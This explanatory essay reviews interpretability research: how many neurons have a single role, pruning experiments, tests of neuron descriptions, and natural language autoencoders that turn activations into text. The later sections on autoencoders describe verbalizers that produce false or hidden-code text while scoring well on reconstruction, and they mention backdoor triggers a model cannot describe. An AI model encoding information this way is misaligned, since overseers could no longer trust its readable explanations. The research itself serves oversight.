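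A neuron's positive and negative activations can represent different things, and some researchers count them separately as two "poles". This choice affects the percentages. If every neuron responded to one topic with positive activations and to an unrelated topic with negative ones, 0% of neurons but 100% of poles would respond to a single topic.

Neurons also have an advantage over SAE features because their contributions add up exactly to the block's output, which leaves no reconstruction error that could contain something undescribed. Anything undescribed must be in neurons without a good description, in activations that the descriptions don't cover, or outside these blocks, for example in the attention heads.

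### From 2% to 90%

One neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. Researchers turned to SAEs to separate these concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a republished 2024 Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet, examined 50 random neurons and 50 random SAE features. The neurons seemed much less interpretable than the features and typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

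Nick Cammarata, who worked on several of the early studies, now thinks that researchers misread the evidence. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) revisits a circuit that Cammarata and a colleague found in an image classifier in 2019 and later published as the original example of superposition. The circuit connects a car feature to a set of neurons for dogs. The two had concluded that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. But according to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination.

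Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of texts might think the neuron combined unrelated things.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to sea voyages and steam engines in general, so it could be counted as having one job or several.

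The old figure, 1.7% by the most generous measure, is not a baseline for the new one because researchers studied different models with different tools. They also used different tests, since having one main job is not the same as having an automatic description that predicts activity well.

Separate evidence suggests that how much stays undescribed depends on the network as well as the tools used to describe it. Cammarata retrained the image classifier InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models. When an architecture allowed only a few neurons to be active at once, automatic descriptions of 100 random neurons distinguished active from inactive examples with 86.6% accuracy.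 That was 43% higher than for a conventional model with the same loss, which implies that the conventional model's accuracy was about 61%. Guessing would give 50%.

Better tools can also improve descriptions without changing the network. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* introduces ROTATE, which splits a neuron's weights into components associated with particular groups of words. In direct comparisons on 150 random neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions based on these components beat descriptions based on the most strongly activating texts in nearly every setting.

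Researchers could measure how much the change in tools and the change in models each contributed by applying both the 2023 and the 2026 tools to an old and a new model, with the same pass mark for all four combinations. An untrained copy of each model would be a useful control, since features of random networks can also receive good descriptions.

### Dropping the weakest activations

Cammarata's percentages count neurons and don't measure how much those neurons affect predictions. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measured some of these effects in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains many small multilayer-perceptron blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts at every token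 and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

For example, a loss of 2.0 nats would rise to 2.058, and the perplexity would rise by about 6%. Some of that increase may come from spoofing, which is damage caused by the zeros themselves rather than by lost information.

A layer's activations don't have to be concentrated like this. If researchers measured them along random perpendicular directions instead of neuron by neuron, a standard result about random rotations implies that the values would be roughly normally distributed. The strongest 7.8% would then contain only about 38% of the total squared size, so dropping the rest would discard most of the activation. The small rise in loss is therefore evidence that individual neurons are better units than arbitrary directions, although the 38% measures squared size, not loss.

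The experiment removes weak activations rather than whole neurons. A neuron dropped at one token may be among the strongest at the next, so the result does not mean the model could work without 92% of its neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. If that holds generally, describing those extremes would cover most of what a neuron does.

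As with SAE reconstructions, a small average rise in loss can hide large effects on a few tokens. Finding those effects would require measuring them separately for each kind of text and task.

The 7.8% also excludes each layer's "shared expert", which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. Their rule keeps about 18% of all active neurons when the shared expert is included, as inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same 2.9% rise in loss.

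inneratom-ai then tested 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep at every token to stay within the same limit. In all four families of conventional models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9%, or about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. The number rose sixfold across the Qwen3 models and 1.4-fold across the Granite models.

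The share matters more for judging whether neurons are natural units, while the number matters more for judging whether a person could follow a prediction. A list of 286,000 neurons for one token would be too long to read, even with a perfect description of each one. But researchers don't always need the complete list. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task.

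Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more specialised than they are, because the router sends each expert only certain tokens. If an expert received mostly code, its neurons would appear selective for code even if they responded to it no more than to anything else. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the router's choice depends less on the token.

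### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on each neuron and summarise what they found. The researchers also traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". For example, a neuron that mainly responds to Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A minority had several, and the researchers accept that some neurons really respond to unrelated things.

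A judge model given the descriptions could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write new passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The second result shows that the description includes something that strongly activates the neuron, but the description may omit other things that activate it.

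The 95% figure needs the same caution as automatic scores for SAE features, because random text is easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 1% of passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive ones. Among 10,000 ordinary passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so the neuron would be strongly active in only 16% of the flagged passages.

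In the most useful test of predictive content, the judge simulated the neuron by predicting its activation on each token from the description alone. The researchers then replaced the real activations with these predictions, which undid 73% of the reversible damage from ablating the neuron. The test covered only text where the neuron was strongly active.

The 73% is a share of the damage that can be restored, which may be less than the total. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 nats, and at most 0.008 can be restored. Undoing 73% of 0.008 restores about 0.0058 nats, or 58% of the original damage. The other 42% would come partly from details that the description gets wrong and partly from effects that the test could not restore.

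A description may also be accurate only for familiar text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the point of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in new situations. It suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, "glitch tokens" that cause strange behaviour, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The worry is reasonable because Ameisen and colleagues could not trace a refusal through a prompt with scrambled spelling, where too much of the activity was reconstruction error. Neurons have no reconstruction error, but their descriptions could fail on the same kind of text.

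### Describing what neurons contribute to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as the text that activates the neuron. They used a method called the J-lens to see which words this vector favours. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, researchers make a small change to the activation at one layer and record how the final layer changes. They average this over many prompts, then use the model's output weights to convert the result into effects on particular tokens.

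Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text and make the same contribution in each, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of text. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the model completes the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the neuron's activity does not mention John. Someone who read only the texts that activate the neuron would see an arbitrary mixture, but the description "adds John" predicts its effect in both cases.

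The J-lens gives an average effect, so it could miss neurons that help with a different word in every prompt, as the pointer-like SAE features that Hoang and colleagues found do. Such a neuron might have no clear reading even if it matters.

Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Each may therefore have an accurate description but a negligible ablation effect, the reverse of an undescribed feature with a large effect. Researchers who removed the neurons one at a time could conclude that none was important.

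In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for detecting harmful text based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers' advantage could come from information in neurons without suitable descriptions, or from a better way of combining neurons that the researchers could have described.

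Even a full set of good descriptions for neurons would leave other parts of a model undescribed. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in neurons but a good deal in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is much greater. Linsefors argues, in part, that superposition everywhere would create too much interference between features. On this view, a method that describes the residual stream directly would still be useful even if every neuron had a good description.

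### Turning an activation into text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe a whole activation in the residual stream instead of one feature at a time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained them for three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA has two parts that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h from one token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and computes an estimate of h.

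Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The researchers trained both parts on these guesses. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbalizer for writing text from which the reconstructor could produce a close match. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

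FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the text is no more useful than always guessing the average. The score was about 0.3–0.4 after training on Claude's guesses and 0.6–0.8 at the end.

Text of fewer than 500 tokens can therefore preserve most of the variance in an activation. The 20–40% that the text loses is comparable to the share that SAEs missed in Gemma 2 9B, although the models differ and the NLAs worked on activation vectors rescaled to the same length.

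### What the text leaves out

Variance is a poor guide to importance, so the FVE does not show whether the missing 20–40% matters for prediction. Researchers test this directly with SAEs by running the later layers on the reconstruction and measuring the rise in loss, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report such a test for ĥ.

They do report experiments on particular behaviours. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's text at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, the word the model went on to use as a rhyme. The researchers changed the text to refer to a mouse, with matching changes such as "cheese" for "carrots". They ran the reconstructor on both versions and added a multiple of the difference to the original activation:

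h′ = h + α‖h‖ · (ĥ_edited − ĥ_original) / ‖ĥ_edited − ĥ_original‖

When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common rhymes became "mouse" and "house". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

This shows that the text contains something relevant to the rhyme, but the intervention leaves h in place, including everything the text omits. A stricter version replaces h with the edited reconstruction. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at a layer that earlier research had identified as important for planning rhymes. The text therefore preserved enough information to control this one decision in Haiku 3.5. The failure in Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret, because the plan may be at another layer or spread over several tokens.

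The model may be unable to put some of the missing information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers, which make a model misbehave when they appear in a prompt, and are uncertain whether an NLA would find safety-relevant information of this kind. A model may be unable to describe its own trigger even when other methods can detect it.

### Whether the text means what it appears to mean

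Reconstruction can be good even when the description is unreadable, because training rewards the verbalizer for text that the reconstructor can use, whether or not a person can understand it. In some early experiments that didn't start from Claude's guesses, the verbalizer's output degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished NLAs for a hidden code by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French before giving it to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information does not depend on the exact wording. It fell much more when they shortened the text to two or three sentences or removed contradictory claims, but both changes also remove information.

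These tests cannot detect a verbalizer that encodes information in false statements. For example, a verbalizer might write "dog" whenever the activation concerns cats, and "cat" whenever it concerns dogs. A reconstructor trained with it would learn to reverse the swap. The reconstruction could be perfect, and might stay perfect after the descriptions were translated into French, even though every description would name the wrong animal.

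*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* describes an experiment close to this example. The researchers trained two NLAs on the small language model Qwen2.5-7B. The first started from Claude's honest guesses, and the second from nonsense that they told Claude to write, which was related to the text but false. After the main training, the first had an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the NLAs' claims against 1,000 new texts and judged 99.3% of the second NLA's claims implausible.

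The first NLA was not much better. Its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, even as its reconstructions improved. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, 0.61, but made more accurate claims. It was right in 64% of its claims about general themes and 24% of its claims about specific details. Across these NLAs, better reconstruction did not mean more truthful text.

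One explanation is that a few true words give the reconstructor most of the information it uses. Even when told to write nonsense, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. The researchers trained another NLA on only the final paragraph of each guess, which is about the last token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also follow a pattern that the reconstructor can decode, as in the example with cats and dogs.

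Reinforcement learning did remove some kinds of falsehood. In another experiment, every guess ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer stopped writing this within 100 training steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor, but a false claim that changes with the activation can still be informative.

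Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their NLAs often invent details. They found that removing true claims from the text worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, although the difference was unreliable for individual texts. True claims were also more likely to appear at several neighbouring tokens, so the researchers recommend looking for repeated themes and confirming them with other methods.

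In some cases, people have understood an NLA's text, made a prediction from it and confirmed the prediction. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's text referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

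### Most features or most of the prediction

The claim that researchers can describe 90% of a network's features is different from the claim that their descriptions account for 90% of its predictions. Suppose a network has 100 features, of which 90 have a description. Removing any described feature raises the loss by 0.01 nats, and the effects add up, so the described features account for 0.9 nats. The share of the total depends on the other ten:

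| Effect of each undescribed feature | Total for all ten | Share of the total effect from described features | The same share if descriptions capture 73% of each effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 0.01 nats | 99% | 72% |
| 0.01 nats | 0.1 nats | 90% | 66% |
| 0.09 nats | 0.9 nats | 50% | 37% |

In every row, 90% of features have a description. The last column allows for imperfect descriptions by using the 73% from Tigges and colleagues as an illustration. It treats that figure as a share of the whole effect, which is generous.

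An extreme case like the last row is possible in a real network. A researcher could describe 4,095 of the 4,096 features in GraphCast's SAE and still miss one whose removal raises a standard measure of forecast error by 19%. In language models, Tigges and colleagues found that stronger activations matter more and are also easier to describe, which suggests that these models are closer to the first row. But they compared strong and weak activations, not described and undescribed neurons. To find out which row fits Qwen3-32B, researchers would have to ablate the 2–4% of poles that Cammarata does not yet understand and compare the damage with that from ablating described poles of similar strength.

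Effects in real networks don't simply add up, so a better test would use all the descriptions at once. Researchers could replace every neuron's activation with a value simulated from its description and measure the loss:

share explained = (L_ablated − L_simulated) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_ablated is the loss when an uninformative constant replaces every activation. This score would give more weight to important neurons, include the damage from missing descriptions, and reflect how errors in one layer affect the next. As with the loss-recovered score for SAEs, researchers would also need to report the rise in loss itself.

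An NLA would need one more step, in which researchers could delete every claim in its text that a reader judges false, paraphrase the rest, and run the model on the activation rebuilt from what remains. The resulting loss would show how much of the prediction depends on statements that a person can understand and believe.
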